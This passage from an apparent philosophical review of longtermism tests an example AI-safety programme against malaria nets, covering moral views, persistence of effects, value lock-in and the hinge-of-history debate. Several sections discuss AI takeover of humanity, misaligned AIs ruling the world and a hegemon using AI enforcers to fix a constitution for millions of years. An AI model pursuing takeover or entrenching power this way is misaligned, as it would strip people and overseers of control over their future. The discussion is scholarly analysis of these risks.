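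On these views, we also have reason to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway. A hypothetical variant of the programme doesn't affect extinction but lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 1 in 100,000. If 10^14 people would live either way, and the dictatorship would take away a tenth of the value of each life, the expected gain is equivalent to saving 100 million lives, 400 times as many as the nets save.

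Because of the non-identity problem, this only works on a "wide" person-affecting view. As Greaves and MacAskill describe it, such a view pairs up the members of the two populations and compares how well each pair fares, even if they are different people. A narrow view can't compare the two futures, which they consider reason enough to reject it. Their reply also needs the two futures to have populations of roughly the same size. That is plausible for a dictator who wants many followers, but less so for an AI takeover. If the ruling AI filled the galaxy with unconscious machines, there would be no one whose life the programme could have improved, and a person-affecting view would treat the case much like extinction.

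### A future that is bad on balance

The arithmetic so far assumes that future lives are good. If the average future life were worse than nothing by even one part in 12,000 of the value of a good life, the expected harm of keeping humanity going would outweigh the 83,000 present lives the programme saves. On the total view, it would then be better not to fund the programme.

Writers who focus on suffering take this possibility seriously. Some think that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, and they worry about *s-risks*, or risks of astronomical amounts of suffering. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, notes that on some of these views, settling other star systems might be a moral catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe empty.

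MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. If miserable lives are as intense as happy ones, the future becomes bad on balance once more than 20% of lives are miserable at a weight of 4, or more than about 9% at a weight of 10. He suspects that work on achieving a very good future is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks, partly because he expects missed opportunities for good to be more common than the creation of bads. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and says he is far from certain. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would reject the calculation.

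Greaves and MacAskill claim that their argument holds even if the future is bad in expectation, because work on AI could make a lasting civilisation less bad. This seems right for the variant that prevents a dictatorship. But it doesn't justify the original programme, which only makes it more likely that there will be a future at all.

The same distinction affects their claim that risk aversion strengthens the case because their proposals reduce the risk of catastrophe. The claim assumes that extinction is among the worst outcomes. Suppose that survival gives a 90% chance of a good future, worth +1, and a 10% chance of an equally bad one, worth −1, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +0.8. A risk-averse person who counts losses ten times as heavily gets 0.9 − 1.0, or −0.1, and prefers extinction.

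### Whether more resources keep adding value

On a *linear* view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. The best possible future would therefore use nearly all reachable resources, and a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. MacAskill points out that this view can look strange, because it implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a wonderful society throughout the Solar System.

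One response is that value grows more slowly than resources and never exceeds some upper limit. A galaxy of happy people would then be better than one happy planet, but not a billion times better. Some also propose such a limit as an answer to fanaticism, the preference for tiny chances of enormous goods.

If there is a limit on how much the whole future can be worth, the nets do more good than the example programme only if that limit is no higher than about 17 billion present lives, roughly twice the number of people alive today. With a limit of 10^14 present lives, the programme could still do far better than the nets, but settling other galaxies would add little. A limit therefore mainly weakens the cosmic part of the argument, and leaves much of the case that rests on a long future on Earth.

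It also matters what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe already contains many other civilisations, ours adds only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, even a flattening curve is almost straight, so the value of the nets and of the programme would shrink by about the same factor, and the comparison between them would hardly change.

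To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. MacAskill objects that such a view can prefer one option to another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. The view also has to say how goods and bads combine, and both obvious answers have awkward results:

| Method | Awkward result |
|---|---|
| Apply the limit to goods and bads separately, then add them | In a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars, one star system's worth of misery can cancel more than half the achievable value |
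| Subtract bads from goods, then apply the limit | If vast amounts of good and bad exactly cancel, one more happy star system turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one |

On the first method, getting rid of suffering matters much more than expansion once civilisation is large. The second method counts suffering less heavily against a large, mostly happy civilisation. But if there is no limit on how bad things can get, it may favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

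### How to compare digital minds with humans

Even if digital minds can be conscious, each may count for more or less than a human. Greaves and MacAskill think it plausible that their moral status would be at least comparable to ours. The digital scenarios contain so many lives that these minds would not be negligible even under much more pessimistic assumptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they are conscious, and that each would then count for a hundredth as much as a person. The 10^18 lives in the digital Earth scenario would be worth 10^14 human lives in expectation, as many as the biological scenario contains.

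The weight could also be above one. MacAskill suggests that larger and more complex minds might have experiences far better than any human's. He cites a survey as limited evidence that experiences differ a lot. Over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the respondents were human, so their answers provide little evidence about what software could feel.

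Counting digital lives is also harder than counting people. A computer that can run ten minds at normal speed might instead run one mind ten times as fast. The total experience could be the same either way, so experienced time is probably a better measure than the number of lives. If well-being adds up, a million exact copies of one happy mind are as good as a million different minds that are equally happy, but if diversity matters, most of the copies may add little.

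Anyone who gives weight to digital minds should also consider animals. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that reducing the suffering of farm animals might do more near-term good than bednets, but they leave it out to avoid comparing species. Comparing humans with software is at least as difficult. Counting digital minds in the long-term benefits while leaving animals out of the near-term ones favours the far future.

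Digital minds can also reduce the programme's value. If AIs replaced humanity and had good lives, human extinction would not leave the future empty. If there were as many of these AIs as people who would otherwise have lived, and their lives were worth 60% as much, preventing the replacement would gain only 40% of the original value, equivalent to 400 million expected lives instead of a billion. Whether it is permissible to bring about such a replacement is a separate dispute.

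### Acting under moral uncertainty

Few people are certain about these questions, so they might average over the moral views they find plausible. Someone with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in a view that counts only existing people would credit the programme with 1% of a billion lives, or 10 million, plus the 83,000. They would favour the programme by a wide margin, even though they are nearly sure that the future lives don't count.

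But this treats a life as the same unit of value on both views, and neither view provides a way to convert its units into the other's. MacAskill shows how much this can matter with a choice between two options. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of a wonderful society limited to the Solar System, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. He divides credence equally among a view with no limits on value, one with a limit only on how good things can be, and one with limits on both how good and how bad they can be.

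If the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on all three views, the cautious option is best and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If one scales the views so that value varies equally on each, the options are nearly equal. If one instead matches the views in pairs, wherever they seem to agree about particular goods or bads, the ambitious option is best by a wide margin.

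MacAskill rejects the first method because it makes the weight of a moral view depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight. On the methods he finds more plausible, the unlimited view has the most influence on choices between futures better than extinction.

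Some moral views are harder to include in any such average. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists work on whether longtermism holds if average well-being or equality matters. It also lists work on partial aggregation, the view that many small claims together can't always outweigh a serious one. The programme gives each person alive today a 1-in-100,000 chance of being saved, whereas a child without a bed net may face a much larger risk of dying from malaria. Under partial aggregation, the child's claim could come first no matter how many people the programme might save.

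## Checking whether the effects would last

A future of 10^14 lives matters to a decision only if the decision affects that future. The estimate of a billion lives assumes that the example programme's effect lasts for that whole future, and the usual objection is that almost nothing people do has effects like that. Most actions *wash out*, meaning that their effects fade until they make no foreseeable difference to later events. A tax cut may noticeably change a country within ten years, but nobody can predict what difference it will make in a thousand.

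Some effects die away, as when a city rebuilds after a fire and ends up much as it would have been anyway. Others last indefinitely, but nobody can tell whether they do good or harm. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher Thorstad reserves the term "washing out" for this unpredictability. His example is a driver who might crash into the future founder of a world government or into her chief opponent. The crash could change history, but its possible benefits and harms largely cancel in expectation.

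Thorstad also gives a formula for how poor forecasting shrinks an estimate. Suppose we start with no idea whether an action's long-run effect is good or bad, so that the possible effects lie symmetrically around zero, and then receive a forecast with some random error. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is the forecast multiplied by

**D = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the forecast error ÷ variance of the true effects)**

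If the errors are typically ten times as large as the true effects, D is about 1%, which reduces the programme's billion lives to 10 million, still 40 times what the bednets save. If the errors are 100 times as large, the billion falls to 100,000, and the nets save more even after adding the 83,000 expected lives of people alive today. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb, 2021) likewise treats forecasts as noisier the further ahead they extend. In its model, near-term projects are the better choice if predictability falls quickly enough, but how quickly it falls is an empirical question.

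The argument requires effects that last for thousands of years rather than millions. For the variant of the programme that makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, the estimated gain of 100 million lives assumes that the dictatorship would last a million years. If it would last only 2,500 years, the gain is 250,000 lives, the same as from the nets. A regime with a 4% chance of collapsing each century would last that long on average, which is still longer than almost every government on record has lasted.

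Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* argues that nobody can justifiably expect anything they do now to have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead. If he is right, the scenarios in which civilisation fills the Milky Way for trillions of years should hardly affect our decisions, but the case based on a few thousand years would still hold.

### What history shows about persistence

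Economists and other social scientists have looked for historical events whose effects are still measurable, and in Thorstad's reading they have mostly not found them. The United States bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam very heavily, but half a century later researchers found no statistically significant differences between the most and least bombed areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

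Some events appear to be exceptions. The introduction of the plough may have changed fertility norms and widened the division of labour between men and women. The African slave trade may have lowered trust and incomes in the regions it hit hardest, and the Catholic Church may have shaped personality traits that psychologists now find in Western populations. Thorstad warns that such findings are few and that other researchers dispute many of them. Most of the events also had immediate effects of comparable importance. The slave trade, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people.

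As Thorstad acknowledges, comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts can't detect an effect that changed both equally, such as the end of the war. Lasting effects also aren't always foreseeable. Farmers in some regions adopted the plough thousands of years ago, and the first to use it couldn't have predicted its consequences for women's employment.

MacAskill thinks past actions have had lasting effects more often than the objection allows. Before the industrial revolution, an early invention brought forward later technical progress, so each later generation was richer than it would have been. Extinct species stay extinct, and preserved texts remain available. These are fair examples, although the benefit of an early invention would presumably end once people had discovered everything there was to discover.

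His main reply is that past instability is a poor guide to a world with advanced AI. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest. Rulers have failed to control the distant future because they died, couldn't determine what their successors would want, and couldn't build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Technology could remove each of these limits.

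### Extinction, takeover and fixed human rule

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay that MacAskill wrote for the research organisation Forethought, sets three conditions for an effect to matter in the very long run. It could easily have turned out otherwise, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it foreseeably changes the expected value of the future. He calls this *persistent path-dependence*. AI could bring about several outcomes that might meet these conditions, but they require different judgements:

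| Outcome | What would last | What makes it a long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | The absence of humans | Human civilisation would have been better than whatever fills the gap, if anything does |
| AI takeover | Control by AI systems | Their civilisation would be worse than a human one |
| Fixed human values or rulers | The values, or the rulers' influence | They are worse than what would otherwise have developed |

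Extinction plainly lasts. Preventing it is less secure, since a later catastrophe could still kill everyone.

MacAskill points out that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. The takeover would be terrible for the people it harmed, but it would be a loss over millions of years only if the AIs' civilisation were worse than ours. Someone who believes that nobody can foresee which civilisations would be better has no basis for saying that it would be worse. MacAskill thinks that anyone who can make this judgement should also be willing to judge whether the future would be better with the United States or with China dominating the world.

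One could reply that any two human societies have far more in common with each other than with a society of AIs. MacAskill answers that human-run futures could still differ enormously in value. That may be true, but we could know that two futures differ in value without knowing which is better. The comparison with AI is easier in at least one respect, because the AIs might not be conscious, and their civilisation might then contain nobody whose life could go well, whereas we know that the people of both superpowers are conscious.

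In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) accepts some of the reasons for paying more attention to extreme concentrations of power. But she has a strong intuition that effects fade, often within years, and isn't sure that these risks are as important as extinction. MacAskill replied in the comments that he sees a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He sees a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, and a somewhat lower chance if the effect must also be predictable.

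His first figure is so low partly because he doesn't count takeover as the end of civilisation. He also thinks humans would probably survive a takeover, because keeping some of them alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources. These are personal estimates, and he gives no model for them.

### How an AI could enforce a constitution for millions of years

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021), he listed the idea of extremely stable societies as a weakness of his case. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have since written one, *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023).

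They define *lock-in* by what an informed observer could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Extinction meets this definition, as does global value lock-in, their term for a moment after which every powerful actor will hold values from a much narrower range than before.

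Under this definition, a future can be locked in even if change remains possible. A dictator who could free his subjects tomorrow, but almost certainly never will, has locked in their future. The society can also keep changing. If whichever country first builds superintelligence will shape everything that follows, its victory is a lock-in event even if its government later changes beyond recognition. The three researchers acknowledge the drawback that the definition also covers a thoughtful society that is open to new arguments but unlikely to hear one that changes its mind.

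MacAskill condenses their mechanism into a few steps. He imagines a hegemon, such as a country, company or alliance that no rival can match militarily, that wants to preserve a constitution forever:

1. The hegemon builds an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AI the means to do so, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
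3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no local accident can destroy them all.
4. Other AIs learn and change as they work, so the hegemon restarts the original from time to time to check that they still follow the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court's interpretation. A written document preserves only what its authors thought to record, whereas a stored mind could answer questions about situations they never imagined.

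Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI can do any task about as well and as cheaply as a person, so it needn't be superintelligent. They admit that nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI the right goals, but think a hegemon would face an easier version of the problem because, without competitors to keep up with, it could use slow and expensive methods to inspect its systems. If people build powerful AI without solving the problem, all three expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world. A failure at step 1 would then lead to AI takeover rather than a return to ordinary politics.

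They are especially confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could stop all technological progress if necessary. They put the chance that such stability could last for trillions of years at 20% or more. These figures are about feasibility, and the report discusses only briefly whether anyone would want to build such a society.

### Copying errors and drifting values

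Physical damage to the stored copies is the easiest problem to solve. Suppose that each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check, and that the system restores whatever version most copies agree on. The majority is then wrong about once in 3,400 checks with three copies, and about once in 2 billion with eleven. More efficient error-correcting codes exist, and the same principle can also protect calculations. The method fails if the errors have a common cause, such as a meteor strike on one building, so the copies have to be far apart. It would also preserve any mistake in the original constitution.

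It is harder to stop an AI's values from changing as it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with our habits, intuitions and factual beliefs, so new experiences can alter what we want. If AI is similar, its values could drift even if every computer works flawlessly. The hegemon could often reset its AIs to an earlier state, or have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. It could also brief several copies of the original in different ways and take a majority vote.

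But the original has to learn a lot about the present world before it can judge anything in it, and after 100,000 years of change, that learning might alter its values. Even without drift, it may be unclear how an old rule applies. A constitution that protects "persons" wouldn't settle whether two merged digital minds have one vote or two.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a sufficiently cautious hegemon could avoid disturbing questions by banning certain research or halting progress in philosophy. That would probably make the regime more stable, but it narrows the claim, because the most secure lock-in is then available to rulers who don't mind stagnation but perhaps not to a society that wants to preserve its ideals while it keeps learning. The three researchers concede that they haven't identified and excluded every possible source of drift.

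### Immortal rulers and designed successors

The effects could last through a hegemon with a constitution, but MacAskill also considers what would happen if the people in power stopped dying. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Longer biological lives could have a similar effect and would give rulers a selfish reason to plan for the distant future.

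The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality would do little by itself to extend their rule.

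It would do more if combined with control over the next generation. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs, whose designers can choose what the AIs want. A dictator could then rule subjects who sincerely support him, so he would need no secret police. Designed minds could also entrench values without a dictator. If moral progress happens partly because the young don't inherit all of their parents' opinions, a society that makes sure its successors share its morality might lose the ability to notice its mistakes.

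People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could choose to become permanently certain of his religion, and others might remove their ability to hold some disreputable opinion because their community expects it. A person who wants to obey a religious teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no motive to undo the change. One could object that the same technology makes it easier than ever to change one's mind. The technology would then increase stability only if those who freeze their values keep power, and they might lose it to people who can still adapt.

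Fewer disruptions from outside would help rulers too. New technologies have often upset established powers, but this would stop at *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point when society has discovered essentially everything it could. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. MacAskill also worries about concentrated power because he thinks people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because a global dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument.

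None of this technology has to be ready at the start. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Seventeen periods, each twice as long as the last, would cover more than a million years. A regime with a 95% chance of getting through each period would have a 42% chance of surviving them all, and one with a 90% chance would have a 17% chance. If security didn't improve and the regime faced a 5% risk in every 10 years, it would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers can keep reducing their risk per year.

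### Rivals, distance and changes of mind

Even a regime that is perfectly stable internally can lose a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then assign an AI to watch every person, though they think much less surveillance would probably be enough. If several powers remained, each could try to make its own constitution permanent, but a more flexible rival might overtake it. MacAskill suggests that countries could instead sign treaties that AIs enforce. Each side would need to verify that the other's military AIs are loyal to the treaty, which would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work internally.

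Rivals would also matter less under *defence dominance*, when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. On Earth, such periods have been temporary. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easy to defend. An attacker would have to cross light years, probably in plain sight, and would know only where the defender's resources had been years earlier. A defender could also surround its system with dust, which would make a fast approach very dangerous. If this is right, the first owners of a star system could keep it indefinitely, and how people first divided up space would affect the distribution of power for as long as civilisation lasted. For example, a rule of first come, first served would favour whoever had the best rockets, while an auction would favour the richest bidder.

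However, secure borders don't stop values from changing. MacAskill acknowledges that ideas can still spread between systems that nobody can conquer. Distance also makes central control harder. A colony 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer to a question, by which time it might have developed very differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that each expedition could carry the same error-corrected values, along with agreed procedures for resolving differences if the colonies later met. That would work only if they had already solved the problem of value drift. The first settlers might also lose their advantage. Hutchinson tentatively expects that faster probes launched later could overtake the early ones, though she grants that a significant speed-up in technological development would make a difference.

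MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might also reflect on his values or give up power. He still counts the dictatorship as path-dependent, because it makes permanent entrenchment more likely and removes the pressure on the dictator to justify himself to others. That seems right for most dictators, but it means the effect might not last. If half of all dictatorships soon gave way to something as good as what they had replaced, preventing one would be worth half as much as if they all lasted.

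Finnveden and his co-authors leave open whether most people would reach similar moral views if they thought for long enough. If they would, who first gained control might matter much less, provided they kept thinking. Lasting harm would then come mainly from people or AIs who stopped thinking too early, or who never shared the starting points that lead humans to agree.

### The record of failed attempts

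People have tried to build permanent regimes before. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire survived about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attribute such failures to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion, and argue that advanced AI could remove all of these causes. For example, a world government would have no foreign neighbours to intervene, and an army of loyal machines would not stage a coup. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have succeeded. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for 250 years, and would last much longer if the United States built superintelligence first and wrote those values into institutions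 that AI enforces.

The reply is partly convincing, because the causes of past collapse might disappear, but a regime would have to survive until they did. Hutchinson notes that technological breakthroughs have often shifted the balance of power, and that transformative AI would bring unusually many of them in a short time. The first few decades might therefore be the hardest to survive. She also doubts that her intuitions about persistence apply to a world that AI has made unrecognisable, which is a good reason not to treat the historical record as decisive for either side.

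### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average, and it falls as events make some outcomes unlikely. If the future has equal chances of being worth 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500. If events before 2100 shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction, the variance falls by roughly a third. On this estimate, much would still be undecided at the end of the century.

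MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to things other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. But the Forethought essay shows no calculation, and the figure is best read as a summary of several judgements. He thinks AGI will probably arrive this century, citing Metaculus forecasts that gave it a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks explosive technological growth will more likely than not follow, and expects it to turn one country's small lead into dominance. He then expects those in power to want to stay there.

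For this last step, he relies on history, including the crusade in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars and the religious persecutions under Mary I and Elizabeth I. These examples show that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs. They are weaker evidence that rulers succeed, since Mary ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass and Elizabeth outlawed it a few years later.

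The estimate also doesn't measure how much anyone can influence the outcome. If two evenly matched powers fought a war for control of the future, the variance might fall sharply even though a $1 billion programme could barely affect who won.

### Whether someone else would fill the gap

The arithmetic for the example programme is based on the assumption that extinction would leave nothing behind, which MacAskill doubts. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop technology and rebuild civilisation, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If no such species appeared, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. He adds that whatever killed humanity might also damage Earth's capacity to support intelligent life.

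Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who occupies this region of space. The adjusted gain is

**original gain × (1 − chance of replacement × value of the replacement relative to humanity)**

For example, MacAskill suggests that preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears if replacement civilisations would be as good as ours on average. This matches his rough odds of 50% that no species takes over and 50% that no aliens arrive, which multiply to a 25% chance of an empty region. In the example programme, this reduces a billion lives to 250 million, still 1,000 times what the nets save.

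The value of the replacement matters more than this exact percentage. If the replacement were 60% as good as human civilisation, the gain would be 550 million lives. If it were more than a third better, saving humanity would be a long-run loss. Schwitzgebel thinks we aren't justified in believing that human extinction is more likely to have bad consequences than good ones a billion years from now. Someone who agrees with him shouldn't count the long-run effect over that period as either a gain or a loss, but could still count the 83,000 expected lives of people alive today.

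The 75% reduction fits some futures much better than others. In the Earth scenario, humanity lasts only about a million years. A new species might need far longer to evolve, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite models in which we probably won't see aliens for billions of years. If so, both would arrive after humanity would have died out anyway. They would replace very little of what an extinction this century had destroyed, and most of the original billion lives would remain. The reduction makes more sense if humans would otherwise have occupied the space for hundreds of millions of years.

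AI is different because it could take over immediately. The example programme is meant to prevent extinction through AI, so our most likely replacement would be the AIs that caused the extinction, and they would probably keep aliens out as well. The programme's long-run gain could then be anything from zero, if the AIs were certain to build a civilisation as valuable as ours, to the full billion, if neither they nor anyone they created felt anything.

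## Checking whether this century is unusually decisive

The estimate of a billion lives for the example programme assumes that humanity will last the full million years if it survives this century. But a civilisation that escapes one catastrophe may meet another a century later, in which case the programme would have done little more than delay extinction. The estimate therefore holds only if the danger will soon fall, which would mean that people alive today happen to live in one of the few centuries that decide humanity's long-term future. Some philosophers think this is too much of a coincidence to believe.

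### The odds against living at the hinge of history

Derek Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", because the next few centuries may decide whether humanity survives to spread through the galaxy. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) tests a more precise version of this claim. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much expected good someone could do then with a unit of resources spent directly. He then asks whether we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

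He chose this definition because it bears on whether to spend money now or invest it. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. An altruist who cares about the distant future should therefore wait, unless today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

His first argument relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, under which you reason, before looking at the evidence, as if you were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If 10^14 people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If people settle 0.1% of the Milky Way's stars and 10^24 are still to come, the chance is 1 in a million trillion, roughly the odds of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

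We can reasonably believe something that had a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has odds of 1 in 10^68, yet we believe what we see when someone deals the cards. But if they come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is similarly suspicious because bad reasoning would explain why it seems true. People think more readily about what is happening around them than about what will happen in 500 years, and those who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to believe the moment is critical. In ancient China, the Qin philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

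Raising the probability that our time is decisive from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance provides a factor of about 3. The arguments that AI or extinction risk makes our time decisive are mostly informal, so MacAskill doubts that they can justify such a large increase.

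### Which prior to start from

MacAskill's wording of the claim assumes that humanity has a long future. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this is a different claim from Parfit's, which is that our time is critical because humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's wording, learning that we live at the hinge would remove any urgency to prevent extinction, because it would guarantee a long future.

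If the claim requires only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, the prior is the average of 1/N over the possible populations, where N is the population in millions, not 1 divided by the average population. A 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. That is more than ten trillion times the prior that MacAskill gets with 10^24 people to come.

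The correction is sound, but it doesn't help the example programme much. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, where we are among the most influential people because hardly anyone comes after us. The programme's billion lives depend on both our being decisive and the future being long, and self-sampling still makes that very improbable.

Ord proposes a different statistical prior, which gives earlier people a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill replies that the prior's results depend heavily on which group one counts, and that it would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. He accepts that early people may have more influence, but thinks this conclusion should come from evidence about their situation.

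That evidence can change the odds greatly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people are all among the first 200 billion ever born, a group that includes the 100 billion or so born so far. Someone who knows only that they belong to this group then has a 1 in 2 million chance of being one of the million. That chance is still small, but it is 500 billion times as high as 1 in a million trillion. The remaining dispute is whether anything distinguishes our own lifetimes from the next few thousand years.

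### What earliness, fast growth and AI add

The present is unusual because everyone lives on one planet. The world economy is tiny compared with an interstellar civilisation's, so a given sum is a larger share of the total. Almost anyone can communicate with almost anyone else, whereas messages between stars would take years. A single disaster could also reach everyone.

The last of these points is weaker than it looks. MacAskill puts the risk of a major asteroid collision at about 1 in 100 million a year, and thinks many people would survive one. A hostile superintelligence would threaten humans on two planets almost as much as on one. Civilisation may also stay on Earth for thousands of years, in which case the single-planet period is much longer than a lifetime.

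He finds the argument from economic growth more convincing. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. If it grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10^19 times today's total for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth has to be brief. Inventions arrive quickly while growth is fast, so if a few of them determine the future, they will probably arrive then. But the argument applies about as well to any of the next few centuries as to this one.

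AI could help identify which century is most decisive. On the view that MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whoever controls the first superintelligence determines how humanity uses everything it can reach. If people build such a system within decades, we are living in the decisive period. The paper treats this as an informal argument that has received little critical scrutiny. MacAskill's more recent estimate, that about a third of the expected variance in the future's value will disappear this century, gives our time far more weight than his original prior would allow. The AGI forecasts behind that estimate make the timing more credible, but they don't show that the results will be permanent.

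His second argument against the hinge claim draws on history. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that women and people of other races mattered less. We would want this person to pass money on to us instead of trying to improve the far future directly. By the same reasoning, we should pass ours to people who will know more than we do.

Mogensen doubts that the argument has a stable meaning. In it, using one's time to create more altruists counts as investment, which adds nothing to a period's influence, but spreading lasting religious values seems to count as direct spending. He also notes that MacAskill mostly compares the present with earlier periods and says little about whether influence rose from one earlier period to the next.

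The government's choice in the example depends on whether the opportunity expires. If it invested its $1 billion at 5%, its successors would have about $130 billion in a century. They could then do far more good if they faced similar risks at similar prices. But they couldn't make today's AI safer, and there would be no successors if AI had killed everyone in the meantime.

### Doomsday and simulation

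The doomsday argument, that fewer people will follow us, relies on the same self-sampling. MacAskill accepts the usual reply, that a person is more likely to exist if more people exist in total. But this doesn't support the hinge claim, because it makes enormous populations more likely, and any given person in an enormous population is less likely to be among the most influential.

Bostrom's simulation argument suggests that we may not be early. A civilisation with vast computing power could run detailed simulations of its ancestors. Bostrom argues that, if simulated minds can be conscious, at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none that reach it run many such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Later people might be especially keen to simulate a century they regarded as the hinge of history.

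If simulated people in our position outnumbered the originals by a million to one, and nothing done in a simulation affected the world outside, the programme's billion lives would shrink to about 1,000. The nets would keep their value because they would also save the simulated children. But the simulation argument doesn't establish which of its alternatives is true, so we can't get a ratio for the calculation from it.

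### Why surviving once is not enough

One can also estimate the value of survival without considering our place in history. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that leading estimates exaggerate this value by confusing one century's risk with the risk over all centuries, ignoring background risk, and assuming that people will fill whatever space they have.

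The first correction concerns a claim by Bostrom that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed that Earth could support 10^16 future lives over a billion years, and multiplied this by the change in probability, 10^-8. But the multiplication is valid only for *cumulative risk*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole period. If the *period risk*, the chance of catastrophe in one century, is always r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

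**1 − (1 − r)^N**

A billion years contains 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving them all, the risk per century, r, would have to be below about 2 in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. A seemingly tiny change in humanity's chance of surviving the whole period can therefore require an extraordinary reduction in the risk in every century. Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading but not strictly false, and adds that people today have little control over the risks of distant centuries.

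The example programme has the same problem. It lowers this century's risk by 1 in 100,000, but the estimate of a billion lives depends on the chance of reaching the end of the million years rising by the same amount.

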